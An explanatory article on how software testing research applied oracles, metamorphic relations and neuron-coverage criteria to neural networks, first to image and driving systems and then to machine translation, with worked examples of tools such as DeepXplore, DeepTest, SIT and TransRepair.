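# Software testing of natural language processing systems, and why it lagged behind image and driving systems

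## What it means to test a trained language system

Software testing is the practice of running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. It includes translation, question answering, dialogue, sorting texts by topic or sentiment, and, in recent years, the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists computational linguistics and language modeling among the field's other names. Most NLP systems are now neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Software testing researchers began working on neural networks in earnest around 2017, mostly on image classifiers and self-driving cars, and were slower to take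 up language. The ideas they applied come from testing ordinary programs, and are easiest to see in an ordinary program.

### Testing an ordinary program

*NLP-assisted software testing* (Garousi, Bauer and Felderer, 2018) explains test cases using a function that returns the absolute value of a number. The function's code has two branches, one that flips the sign of a negative input and one that returns any other input unchanged. A test case consists of one or more inputs and the expected output. This function needs at least two test cases, one with a positive integer and one with a negative integer. The inputs 5 and −5, each with the expected output 5, form a small test suite.

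Testing a function that returns a number's absolute value requires a way to decide that 5 is the right output for −5. The person, written specification or other program that decides this is a test oracle. A rule for deciding whether a set of tests is enough, such as the two inputs 5 and −5, is a test adequacy criterion. The usual criteria rest on code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the test suite executes. The input 5 alone executes only one of the function's two branches, so if the programmer forgot to flip the sign in the other, a suite with only that input will never reveal the mistake. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, describes executing a piece of code as a necessary condition for finding its defects. Execution isn't sufficient, because a line can run correctly on a thousand inputs and fail on the next,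 but measuring coverage still helps testers find code that no test has run.

Oracles can be wrong too. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) compares real oracles with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that is always right. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls the two possible errors misses and false alarms. An unsound oracle produces misses, where the tester believes the program passed although it did something wrong. An incomplete oracle produces false alarms, where the tester believes the program failed although it behaved properly. Neither is much of a worry with absolute values, but false alarms are a constant worry in language testing. Zhang and colleagues list them as rare in traditional testing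 and prevalent in the testing of machine learning.

### Code coverage and learned rules

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to the result and passes it on. Training sets the weights. In *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a shift from deduction to induction. Programmers used to write the rules that govern a system, and now an algorithm infers them from data. As a result, some of the system's most critical behaviour has no complete specification and may not even have source code.

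Code coverage is nearly useless for judging whether a trained language system has been tested enough. The code of a network is mostly multiplications and additions, and every input goes through all of it. No line specifically handles sarcasm or double negatives, so a tester who forgets those cases can still execute every line.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared code coverage with a proposed alternative, neuron coverage, on 15 networks for recognising images, steering cars and detecting malware. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set threshold at least once. Ten randomly picked inputs executed every line of Python code for every network, and for most networks a single input was enough. The same ten inputs produced neuron coverage of 0.3% to 33.1%. Code coverage can still help catch a crash in the surrounding Python, but it cannot distinguish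 a thorough test suite for the learned behaviour from a careless one, because ten inputs can score as highly as ten million. The experiment shows that line coverage reaches its maximum while much inside the network has yet to vary, but it doesn't establish that neuron coverage is the right replacement.

Choosing test inputs is harder for a language system than for ordinary software. A programmer testing an absolute-value function knows there are two kinds of input, negative and non-negative numbers, but nobody has such a list for a system that reads English. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that large language models are so sensitive to phrasing, and their failures so sparse, that confidence in them often requires millions of test inputs. Failures are also less informative. A developer can trace a failure in ordinary software to a place in the code and repair it,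 but the cause of a language model's failure may lie somewhere in billions of trained weights, and retraining to fix it can change the model's behaviour on other inputs.

### The oracle problem and metamorphic relations

Once a tester has the million inputs, a person or program must judge the million outputs. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) defines the oracle problem as the situation in which verifying the result of a given test case is extremely difficult or impossible. The definition includes cases where an oracle exists but takes too many resources to use.

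The usual oracle for a trained model is a set of human labels. For a sentiment classifier, annotators mark each review as positive or negative, and any output that differs from the label counts as a failure. Terragni gives several reasons why this approach fails for large language models. Paying annotators for millions of labels is rarely feasible. Developers used to have labelled data left over from training, but they now start from a model that someone else has trained, so they often have none. The outputs are also hard to judge because they are open-ended and depend heavily on context, several may be valid at once, and the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. A sentence may have a dozen good French translations, and two competent annotators may not agree on which are good.

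Metamorphic testing is the software testing community's main way to test programs without an oracle, a means of checking whether an output is correct. It predates the systems discussed here by decades. In *Metamorphic Testing: A New Approach for Generating Next Test Cases*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) sought to make further use of test cases that a program had already passed, with a method that does not assume an oracle exists. Chen, Kuo and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that finds the shortest path between two points *a* and *b* in a large network. Checking that a path is the shortest could mean listing every possible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially. But in a network without one-way links, the shortest path from *b* to *a* must be as long as the one from *a* to *b*. If the program returns two different lengths, the tester knows it is faulty without knowing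 the right length.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, state the general form. Let *f* be the system under test and let x₁, …, xₙ be two or more inputs. A metamorphic relation is an implication from an input relation Rᵢ to an output relation Rₒ:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Whenever the inputs stand in the relation Rᵢ, the outputs should stand in the relation Rₒ. The corresponding oracle reports a fault when Rᵢ is true and Rₒ is false. In practice a tester takes an existing input x₁, the source input, and transforms it into a follow-up input x₂ in such a way that Rᵢ holds. (Chen, Kuo and colleagues allow a looser definition that mixes inputs and outputs in one relation, but the implication covers almost all the relations that Cho and colleagues collected for language.)

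Their worked example uses natural language inference, a standard NLP task. The system receives a premise and a hypothesis and must output one of three labels: "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two are incompatible, "neutral" if neither is the case. The relation is:

- Rᵢ: x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁.
- Rₒ: f(x₁) = f(x₂).

Cho and colleagues ran a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on an input and its paraphrase, keeping the prompt's instructions identical so that only the text under test changed. The model output "neutral" for the original and "entailment" for the paraphrase. Rᵢ holds but Rₒ does not, so the oracle reports a fault. "Neutral" was correct, because the premise gave no evidence that the man it described was performing rather than playing at home, but the test didn't require anyone to know this.

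That independence from a known right answer is useful because the right answer can be contentious. In *LLMORPH*, a description of their testing tool, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) give a case where the transformation only adds spaces. The text says that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asks what geological features glaciers form. GPT-4o's output was "unknown" for the original and "cirque" for the version with extra spaces. Cho and colleagues count "unknown" as correct because, they say, cirques form glaciers and not the other way round. Glaciers do carve cirques, but the text doesn't mention this and the prompt restricted the answer to what is in the text, so "unknown" is still defensible. Testers can flag the inconsistency without settling which answer is right, because extra spaces should not change the answer.

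A test can also check for a relation between outputs other than equality. Terragni mentions that when a system extracts facts from text, swapping two entities in an asymmetrical relation, such as parent and child, should flip the extracted relation.

A violation shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. If both outputs are wrong in the same way, the test passes and the error is missed. The method also depends on Rᵢ actually holding between the inputs. Swapping *a* and *b* in a network is an exact operation, but "is a paraphrase of" is a judgement about meaning, and a careless paraphrase turns a correct pair of outputs into a false alarm. Rₒ can be just as imprecise. Comparing two labels is trivial, but for free text LLMORPH uses a second, smaller language model to score how similar two outputs are, with a default threshold of 0.8 for "the same", so the oracle then contains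 a trained model with errors of its own.

### Seeing inside the model

Metamorphic testing is a form of black-box testing because it needs only inputs and outputs. White-box testing also uses the system's internals, such as the source code of an ordinary program or the weights and neuron outputs of a neural network. Pei and colleagues needed these internals to count active neurons and to compute how to alter an image so that more neurons would become active. LLMORPH sends text to a language model through OpenAI's public interface and gets text back. That interface doesn't provide neuron outputs, so only someone who holds the weights can apply a criterion based on neurons.

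Most current language models use a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft describes in detail. The system first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through 12 to 96 or more layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's numbers by mixing in those of other tokens, weighted by relevance. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the numbers for "it" should draw on those for "chicken", but if "tired" is changed to "wide", "it" refers to the road. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this mixing in parallel and can pick up different kinds of relationship. After the last layer, a final component assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next. Selection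 usually involves chance, which is one reason the same prompt can yield different outputs. Because the network runs again for each new token, a long answer takes hundreds of passes, whereas an image classifier needs one. A tester who wants to know whether a neuron was active must therefore also decide which token to look at.

### Two research communities

Software testing researchers publish mainly at four software engineering conferences, the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), Foundations of Software Engineering (FSE), Automated Software Engineering (ASE) and the International Symposium on Software Testing and Analysis (ISSTA). A leading journal is *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* (TOSEM). NLP researchers, who build and evaluate language systems, publish at meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and at Empirical Methods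 in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). They mostly use the terms benchmarks, metrics and evaluation, while software testers use test suites, oracles and adequacy. Metamorphic testing is still largely the work of software testing researchers. Cho and colleagues found 44 papers that use explicit metamorphic relations to test language systems, all from 2018 or later. The most frequent peer-reviewed venues were ICSE, ASE and FSE, with 14 papers between them.

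Testing language systems is easily confused with a neighbouring field, "NLP-assisted software testing", in which language processing is the tool and some other program is under test. Garousi and colleagues reviewed 67 papers in that field. A typical system reads a written requirement, for example that a user with a valid password should be able to log in, and generates test cases for the login page. Current work uses large language models to write the tests, and Augusto, Bertolino and colleagues gathered 130 articles on it in *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025). They began by searching for titles that combine "test" with "large language model" or its abbreviation, but such titles are just as likely to match papers on testing language models. Zhang and colleagues proposed keeping "machine learning testing" for tests of learned systems and "machine learning-based testing" for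 tests that use them. Keyword searches don't separate the two, so a raw count of hits can greatly overstate how much work there is on testing language systems.

Borg, Hagelborn and colleagues (2022) were testing a dialogue system for practising Swedish. In *Quality Assurance of Generative Dialog Models in an Evolving Conversational Agent*, they wrote that their own software testing community had published "relatively few papers" on testing machine learning for language applications, compared with image classification and recognition, especially the perception systems of cars.

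The remark takes up two sentences in a section on related work. Borg and colleagues based it on earlier literature reviews and a 2020 workshop keynote in which the testing researcher Shin Yoo called for more work on language, not on a count of their own. They also had some stake in the claim, since they presented their paper as a pioneering response to such calls. The claim is about what one community published, not whether anyone was testing language systems. They named only two exceptions, a study of an adequacy measure and a tool for testing dialogue systems. The list was incomplete, because in 2019 Zhang and colleagues had already given machine translation and natural language inference their own sections, alongside one on autonomous driving.

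## 2017 to 2019: coverage criteria are invented on images and driving

The image and driving research that Borg and colleagues used as their comparison began in 2017 with DeepXplore, the program for which Pei and colleagues invented neuron coverage. Much of their motivation came from self-driving cars. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot crashed because its software failed to pick out a white trailer against a bright sky, and a Google car hit a bus after its software wrongly predicted that the bus would yield. Pei and colleagues pointed out that neither situation was in the companies' test sets. They wanted a program that would search for such cases without needing people to label images.

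### DeepXplore

DeepXplore tests several networks that do the same job, for instance three networks that name the object in a photograph. If two of them disagree, at least one is wrong, so disagreement can stand in for a test oracle. Software testers call this differential testing and had already used it on compilers and other ordinary programs. DeepXplore alters images until the networks disagree:

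1. It takes a photograph, the seed, that all the networks put in the same class *c*, say "car".
2. It picks one network *j* at random, and one neuron *n* that no test has activated so far.
3. It computes a gradient, which gives for every pixel the effect of a small increase in brightness on the score below.
4. It changes the pixels a little in the direction that raises the score.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, with a fresh inactive neuron each time, until network *j* and the others put the image in different classes. Then it saves the image and moves to the next seed.

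The score for an image x is:

Σᵢ≠ⱼ Fᵢ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Fᵢ(x)[c] is the probability that network *i* assigns to class *c*, and fₙ(x) is the output of the inactive neuron. The score rises when the other networks still classify the image as a car, when network *j* doesn't, and when the neuron comes closer to activating. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance these three goals. Training uses the same kind of gradient to adjust the weights, but DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

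Without limits, this procedure could turn a photograph into noise, so Pei and colleagues restricted the changes to ones a camera might produce. DeepXplore could brighten or darken the whole image evenly, cover one rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

With 2,000 seeds for each of the 15 networks, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs per network that caused a disagreement. Finding one took less than a second on a laptop, on average. Its inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of randomly picked inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network fail.

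Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on handwritten digits three times with the neuron coverage term and three times without it. The term raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, and the number of disagreements fell each time, in one run from 871 to 776. The altered images were further from their seeds, which Pei and colleagues count as greater diversity. They argue, reasonably, that a thousand disagreements with one cause are less useful than a few with different causes, but distance from the seed doesn't measure the number of causes.

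A separate experiment better supports the idea that active neurons reflect what is in an image. In a network with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits.

Differential testing misses any mistake that all the networks make. It also needs at least two networks for the task, which a developer with a single product may not have.

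### DeepTest

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) needed only one network, because it replaced the comparison between networks with a metamorphic relation. A car should steer in much the same way on the same road with or without fog. The team presented it at ICSE in 2018, and two of the four authors had also worked on DeepXplore.

DeepTest tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition run by the online school Udacity. Each network takes camera images and outputs a steering angle. DeepTest changed the images in nine ways: brightness, contrast, blur, fog, rain, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation.

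The strictest relation would require identical angles before and after a change, but a car can safely steer a little differently. Tian and colleagues therefore allowed an error margin:

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ᵢ is the angle the human driver chose in the original scene, θₜᵢ is the network's angle on the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. DeepTest reports an error when the inequality fails. The relation still needs the human driver's angle as a label, but one recorded angle can be used for every altered copy of the image.

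DeepTest also searched for combinations of changes that raised neuron coverage. It applied random pairs of changes to an image, kept the results that activated new neurons, and tried the successful changes again. A set of 100 original images covered 46% of the neurons in the image-reading part of Chauffeur, the third-placed network. Applying seven of the changes one at a time, at ten settings each, produced 7,000 images and 75% coverage. The search reached 88% with 254 images.

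With λ set to 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors, of which the researchers' own inspection found only 130 to be false alarms. The total is less informative than it looks, because one network, Rambo, produced 4,112 of the errors in fog alone, and the coverage-guided search found only 820. The rest came from fog, rain and single changes, which don't require neuron coverage. The search found many errors for the relatively few images it generated, but Tian and colleagues didn't report how many errors random combinations of the same changes would have exposed.

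They also measured whether coverage varies with the steering angle. The correlation was 0.78 for one network but −0.10 and −0.11 for the other two. All three correlations were statistically significant, and the paper concludes that coverage is correlated with the diversity of inputs and outputs. That conclusion is generous for the two networks with very weak correlations.

Tian and colleagues reduced one network's errors by retraining it with some of the foggy and rainy images. Its mean squared error on other foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10, and on rainy ones from 0.13 to 0.07.

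### Counting neurons more finely

Both tools relied on the same measure. For a set of neurons N, a test suite T and a threshold t, neuron coverage is:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

(The formula in the DeepXplore paper has "for all" where this one has "for at least one", but the accompanying text makes the intended meaning clear.)

The share of neurons covered depends heavily on the threshold and the network. With a threshold of 0.75, all 10,000 images in a standard test set of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of neurons in Pei and colleagues' three digit-recognition networks. *Towards Improved Testing for Deep Learning* (2019), a short critique, calls the criterion coarse because, in experiments it cites, 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of neurons. In *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), a single random input covered nearly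 100% of neurons in a network that recognises human activities.

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, traced part of the trouble to the use of one threshold for every neuron. Some neurons always have small outputs and others always have large ones. They instead ran the training data through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest output, lowₙ and highₙ. Their k-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach:

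KMNC(T, k) = Σₙ (sections of n that T reaches) / (k · |N|)

Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range. Let U be the number of neurons that exceed highₙ on at least one test, and L the number that fall below lowₙ on at least one:

NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 · |N|)

A made-up network with four neurons shows how the measures differ. The table gives each neuron's output on three test inputs, with a threshold of 0.5 and k = 4.

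| Neuron | Range in training | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Ever above 0.5? | Sections reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | yes | 2 |
| n₂ | 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | yes | 2 |
| n₃ | 0 to 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | no | 3 |
| n₄ | 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | yes | 1 |

Three of the four neurons exceed 0.5 at least once, so neuron coverage is 75%. Neuron n₃ counts as uncovered even though the tests exercise most of its range, and no input resembling the training data could cover it.

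For k-multisection coverage, the sections of n₁ are 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1. Its outputs cover two of them, because 0.9 and 0.8 fall in the same section and 0.6 falls in another. The sections of n₃ are 0.1 wide, and its outputs cover three. The outputs of n₄ cover one, because 0.3 and 0.4 share a section and 1.2 is outside the range. Across all four neurons, the total is 8 of 16 sections, or 50%. Boundary coverage is 1/8, or 12.5%, because n₄ exceeds its upper limit and no other neuron leaves its range. The input x₂ adds one section of n₃ to k-multisection coverage but adds nothing to neuron coverage.

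Ma and colleagues tried their criteria on networks that classify handwritten digits and on networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. For a digit network with 148 neurons, they added 10,000 adversarial examples to the 10,000 original test images. With k set to 10,000, multisection coverage rose from 39.7% to 52.3% and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%, while plain neuron coverage barely changed. They took this as a sign that their criteria are sensitive to the inputs on which networks fail.

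There are two problems with that inference. The added images doubled the size of the test suite, and adding images of any kind cannot lower coverage. The size of the rise also depended on the attack. On an ImageNet network, one attack raised boundary coverage from 4.1% to 11.5% and another only to 4.7%, although both are designed to make networks fail. Ma and colleagues cautioned that higher coverage does not necessarily mean that new defects have been detected.

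### Measuring distance from the training data

Counting how many neurons pass a threshold is little help in deciding whether a particular input is worth testing. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed measuring how unfamiliar each input is to the network. They compare the input's activation trace, which is the outputs of a chosen set of neurons, with the traces of the training data.

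Likelihood-based surprise adequacy estimates how densely the m training traces crowd around the new one. K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when two traces coincide:

f̂(x) = (1/m) · Σᵢ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f̂(x)

An input in a sparse region has a low density and so a high surprise. The distance-based version applies to classifiers:

DSA(x) = distₐ / dist_b

Here distₐ is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace in the class that the network predicts, and dist_b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. If dist_b is 8, the surprise is 0.25 when distₐ is 2 and 0.75 when distₐ is 6.

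Surprise coverage scores a test suite by dividing the range of surprise values, from zero to a chosen upper limit, into equal buckets and reporting the share that contain at least one input. The upper limit excludes extremely surprising inputs because they are often irrelevant. For example, a photograph of a traffic sign would have a high surprise value for an animal classifier but would not test anything useful.

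On two standard image collections, the networks were less accurate on more surprising images. This result is stronger than most evidence for coverage because it includes ordinary test images as well as adversarial ones. Kim and colleagues also used surprise to choose images for retraining. In one comparison on handwritten digits, retraining on 100 images from the full range of surprise raised accuracy on adversarial examples to 28.69%, compared with 15.60% for 100 images from the least surprising quarter. (They describe this as a 77.5% increase, but the two figures imply about 84%.) The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons.

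The measure also depends on which neurons the tester picks. Kim and colleagues scored how well it separated adversarial images from ordinary ones, on a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. For one attack on the digit network, likelihood-based surprise scored over 99% when computed from three of the layers and 37.96% when computed from the last hidden layer.

### What the methods took from images

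The images in the digit collection are all 28 by 28 pixels, so they fill the same input neurons, and each passes through the network once. This makes their activation traces easy to compare. Traces for sentences are harder to compare because sentences differ in length and producing one takes many passes. Ma, Tian, Kim and their colleagues all suggested "unrolling" networks with loops, which means treating each repetition as another set of layers. Tian and colleagues did this for the part of Chauffeur that processes sequences, and found that different changes to an image activated almost the same neurons there. They left the problem for future work, and other researchers later rebuilt the criteria for recurrent networks and transformers.

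DeepXplore searches by making small changes to input values. It can raise a pixel from 120 to 121, but it can't change a word like "cat" by a small amount. Pei and colleagues got around this for Android malware, where each feature of an app is either present or absent. They restricted DeepXplore to adding entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, because additions there don't stop the app from working. It found disagreements for all 2,000 seeds. Language has no such safe edit, since adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning.

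The oracles also rely on the assumption that a small change to the input leaves the right answer the same. This is plausible for a slightly darker photograph, but it can fail even for images. Tian and colleagues discarded changes such as large rotations because they might change the correct steering angle. Finally, each network gives one short answer, a class or an angle, and two classes either match or they don't. Translations are harder to compare because several can be right.

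### Does higher coverage find more faults?

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argued that the criteria rested on a bad analogy with ordinary code. It was presented at ICSE on 31 May 2019, later in the same session as the talk on surprise adequacy.

In the absolute-value function, one negative input can represent all the others because they take the same branch. Li and colleagues' preliminary experiments suggested that neuron criteria don't group images this way. Adversarial examples were spread throughout the finely divided space, while natural images were very sparse in it, so reaching a new region indicates little about whether it contains a fault. They concluded that earlier tools had probably found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, not because they achieved high coverage. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing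 Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) repeats the argument and extends the scepticism to testing that aims to find and fix faults.

A larger experiment followed from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard methods for generating adversarial examples and added a term that pushes a layer's neurons towards more even activity, which raises coverage. With these they generated 2,095 test suites, containing over 200,000 images, for eight image and driving networks. They then checked how coverage correlated with three qualities of a suite, with 64 results for each:

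| Quality | How they measured it | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | success of the adversarial attack | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | two automatic scores of image realism | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Impartiality | how evenly the network's outputs spread over the possible outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as the target when generating tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues said they were not claiming that the measure is useless, and noted that researchers also dispute the link between code coverage and defect detection in ordinary programs. Their experiment tested only one way of raising coverage and only adversarial defects, so it leaves open whether coverage helps to find mistakes on natural images.

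The evidence from natural images was no more encouraging. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites two earlier studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in a test set. It also objects to counting misclassified inputs, because many of them fail for the same reason, and instead groups the failures by likely cause and counts the groups. The same objection applies to the thousands of errors reported for DeepXplore and DeepTest.

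Other researchers kept the idea of coverage and tried to build a better criterion. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a criterion and argued that their own, NLC (for "neural coverage"), meets all of them while the older ones don't. NLC measures a whole layer at once, using the covariance matrix of the layer's outputs over the test suite. This matrix records how much each neuron varies and how much each pair of neurons varies together. In the four-neuron example, n₂ rises from 0.1 to 0.7 as n₁ falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage miss this pattern because they treat each neuron separately.

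Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object to the new criterion, NLC, in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They observe that it lacks two properties that testers expect of any coverage criterion: adding a test should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests should not matter. Two of the five authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped to invent surprise adequacy, a rival measure.

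Measures of spread can easily break the rule about adding tests, because a new test can lower them. If a neuron's output is 0 on one test and 1 on another, the variance is 0.25, and a third test with an output of 0.5 lowers it to about 0.17. A tester who saw coverage fall might discard a good test. The review also questions the experiments supporting NLC, which rely on an assumed ranking of test suites from worse to better.

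## 2018 to 2021: software testers take up machine translation

Users of Google Translate can't see its neuron outputs, so the software testers who took up machine translation in 2018 mostly relied on metamorphic relations instead of neuron coverage.

Translation was a convenient first target because anyone could send sentences to Google Translate or Bing Microsoft Translator, and bilingual readers could easily spot mistakes. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) reports that Google Translate had more than 500 million users in 2016. Mistranslations could also be serious. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post that said "good morning", because Facebook's software had translated it into Hebrew as "attack them".

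Developers normally scored a translation system by comparing its output with reference translations written by people. The most common score, BLEU, depends on how many short word sequences the two share. Sun and Zhou (2018) argued in *Metamorphic testing for machine translations* that BLEU is unreliable on short sentences, which are typical of the internet. BLEU also requires someone to write a reference for every test sentence. A metamorphic relation needs no references, so a tester can use any sentence from a news site.

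### The first tests

Sun and Zhou tested Google's and Microsoft's English-to-Chinese translation with very short sentences such as "Tom likes Nike". If the tester replaces Tom with another person, or Nike with another brand, only that word should change in the Chinese. The rule is nearly exact for such sentences, but He and colleagues point out that it works only for simple ones with a subject, a verb and an object. In *A Monte Carlo Method for Metamorphic Testing of Machine Translation Services* (2018), Pesu, Zhen and colleagues assessed Google, Microsoft and the Chinese service Youdao. *SemMT* (2020), which describes a later testing tool, credits Pesu, Zhen and colleagues with the first metamorphic tests of translation.

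A team made up largely of engineers at Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, took a different approach. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Untestable Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to check translations while real users were requesting them. Their method compares a sentence with its own translation, so it isn't metamorphic. It assumes that each word or phrase should have one counterpart in the translation, and looks for words that are missing or repeated:

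1. From 16 million translated sentence pairs, it learns which English and Chinese words occur together. The relevance of two words is n(s, d) / √(n(s) · n(d)), where n(s, d) is the number of pairs containing both and n(s) and n(d) are the numbers containing each. If "I" and its Chinese equivalent occur in the same three pairs and no others, the relevance is 3 / √(3 · 3) = 1.
2. It keeps the ten most relevant translations of each word.
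3. For each word in a user's sentence, it looks for any of those ten in the translation. If it finds none, it reports a missing word. It skips words like "the", which often have no counterpart even in good translations.
4. It also reports a word that occurs several times close together in the translation if the original has fewer words that could account for it.

In one Chinese message, an aunt had given a red envelope to "your mother", but the translation left out the mother and had the aunt give it to "you". In another case, a Chinese translation contained the phrase for "can never be changed" four times instead of once.

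Zheng and colleagues labelled 1,000 translations by hand. Between 30% and 52% of the reports of missing words were correct, depending on the type of text and the direction of translation, compared with 12% to 28% when they used an ordinary dictionary. Reports of repeated words were correct 33% to 80% of the time, but only 18 of the 1,000 translations had this fault.

WeChat ran the checker on about 12 million translations a day. Over six months, the share of translations with a reported violation fell from 18.6% to 4.1% for English to Chinese and from 8.2% to 4.2% for Chinese to English. Many of the reports were probably false alarms, and the developers used the same checker to improve the translator and to measure it. Still, the decline is better evidence of practical use than a count of errors in another company's product.

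### Structure-invariant testing

He and colleagues extended Sun and Zhou's idea to ordinary news sentences. In a longer sentence, changing one word can legitimately move other words around, so they compared the grammatical structure of the translations instead of the words. Their tool, SIT, works in four steps:

1. It hides one noun or adjective in a sentence and asks BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words, for replacements that fit.
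2. It sends the original and all the new sentences to the translator.
3. It runs a parser on each translation. The parser lists grammatical relations between words, for example that an adjective modifies a noun.
4. It counts the relations of each type and adds up the differences. If the total exceeds a threshold, SIT reports the original together with the new sentence whose translation differs most.

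For translations t and t′, where nᵣ is the number of relations of type r, the distance is:

D(t, t′) = Σᵣ |nᵣ(t) − nᵣ(t′)|

Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese. When SIT replaced "smart" with "tall", the translation meant "I live on campus, I am tall". This translation left out the people and added a clause, so its structure no longer matched that of the first.

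Pinjia He and colleagues translated 200 English sentences from CNN articles on politics and business, along with variants of them, into Chinese. SIT reported 92 sentence pairs for Google Translate and 100 for Bing, of which 64 (69.5%) and 70 respectively contained a real error. A simpler version that compared the translations character by character was right in 55% of its reports for Google and 58.8% for Bing.

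A report counted as correct if either translation contained any error. Because He and colleagues didn't measure how often randomly chosen pairs contain an error, it's unclear how much of the 70% comes from comparing structures. Some of it must, because the share of correct reports on Bing rose to 86% when they raised the threshold to 15.

Some of the false alarms occurred because BERT produced nonsense, such as "on the fact" in place of "on the way", or because the parser made mistakes. Others occurred when correct translations had different structures, such as the Chinese equivalents of "10 years from now" and "after 10 years".

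### TransRepair

In *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation*, Zeyu Sun (not the Sun of Sun and Zhou), Zhang and colleagues (2019) also replaced single words, but their tool, TransRepair, tried to fix the translations as well. The paper opens with an example in which Google Translate turned "Men do good research in computer science" into a Chinese sentence about "very good" research, but turned the same sentence about women into one about "a lot of" research. It appeared at ICSE in 2020, as did the paper on SIT.

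TransRepair uses a list of 131,933 pairs of words that occur in similar contexts, such as "boys" and "girls", to swap a noun, adjective or number in a sentence. It discards the new sentence if the new word plays a different grammatical role. It then compares the translations of the two sentences. Because the translations should differ where the word was swapped, it tries deleting one differing stretch from each and keeps the highest similarity score. One of its four similarity measures divides the length of the longest common subsequence (the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order) by the length of the longer text.

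The computer science example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that each of these units counts as one word:

- men / in / computer science / did / very good / research
- women / in / computer science / did / a lot of / research

Deleting "men" and "women" leaves five words in each translation, of which four match in order, so the similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. Deleting "very good" and "a lot of" also gives 0.8. If only the subject had differed, the score would have been 1. Sun and colleagues used 100 hand-labelled translations to choose a cut-off of 0.963 for this measure. The pair scores below that, so TransRepair would report it.

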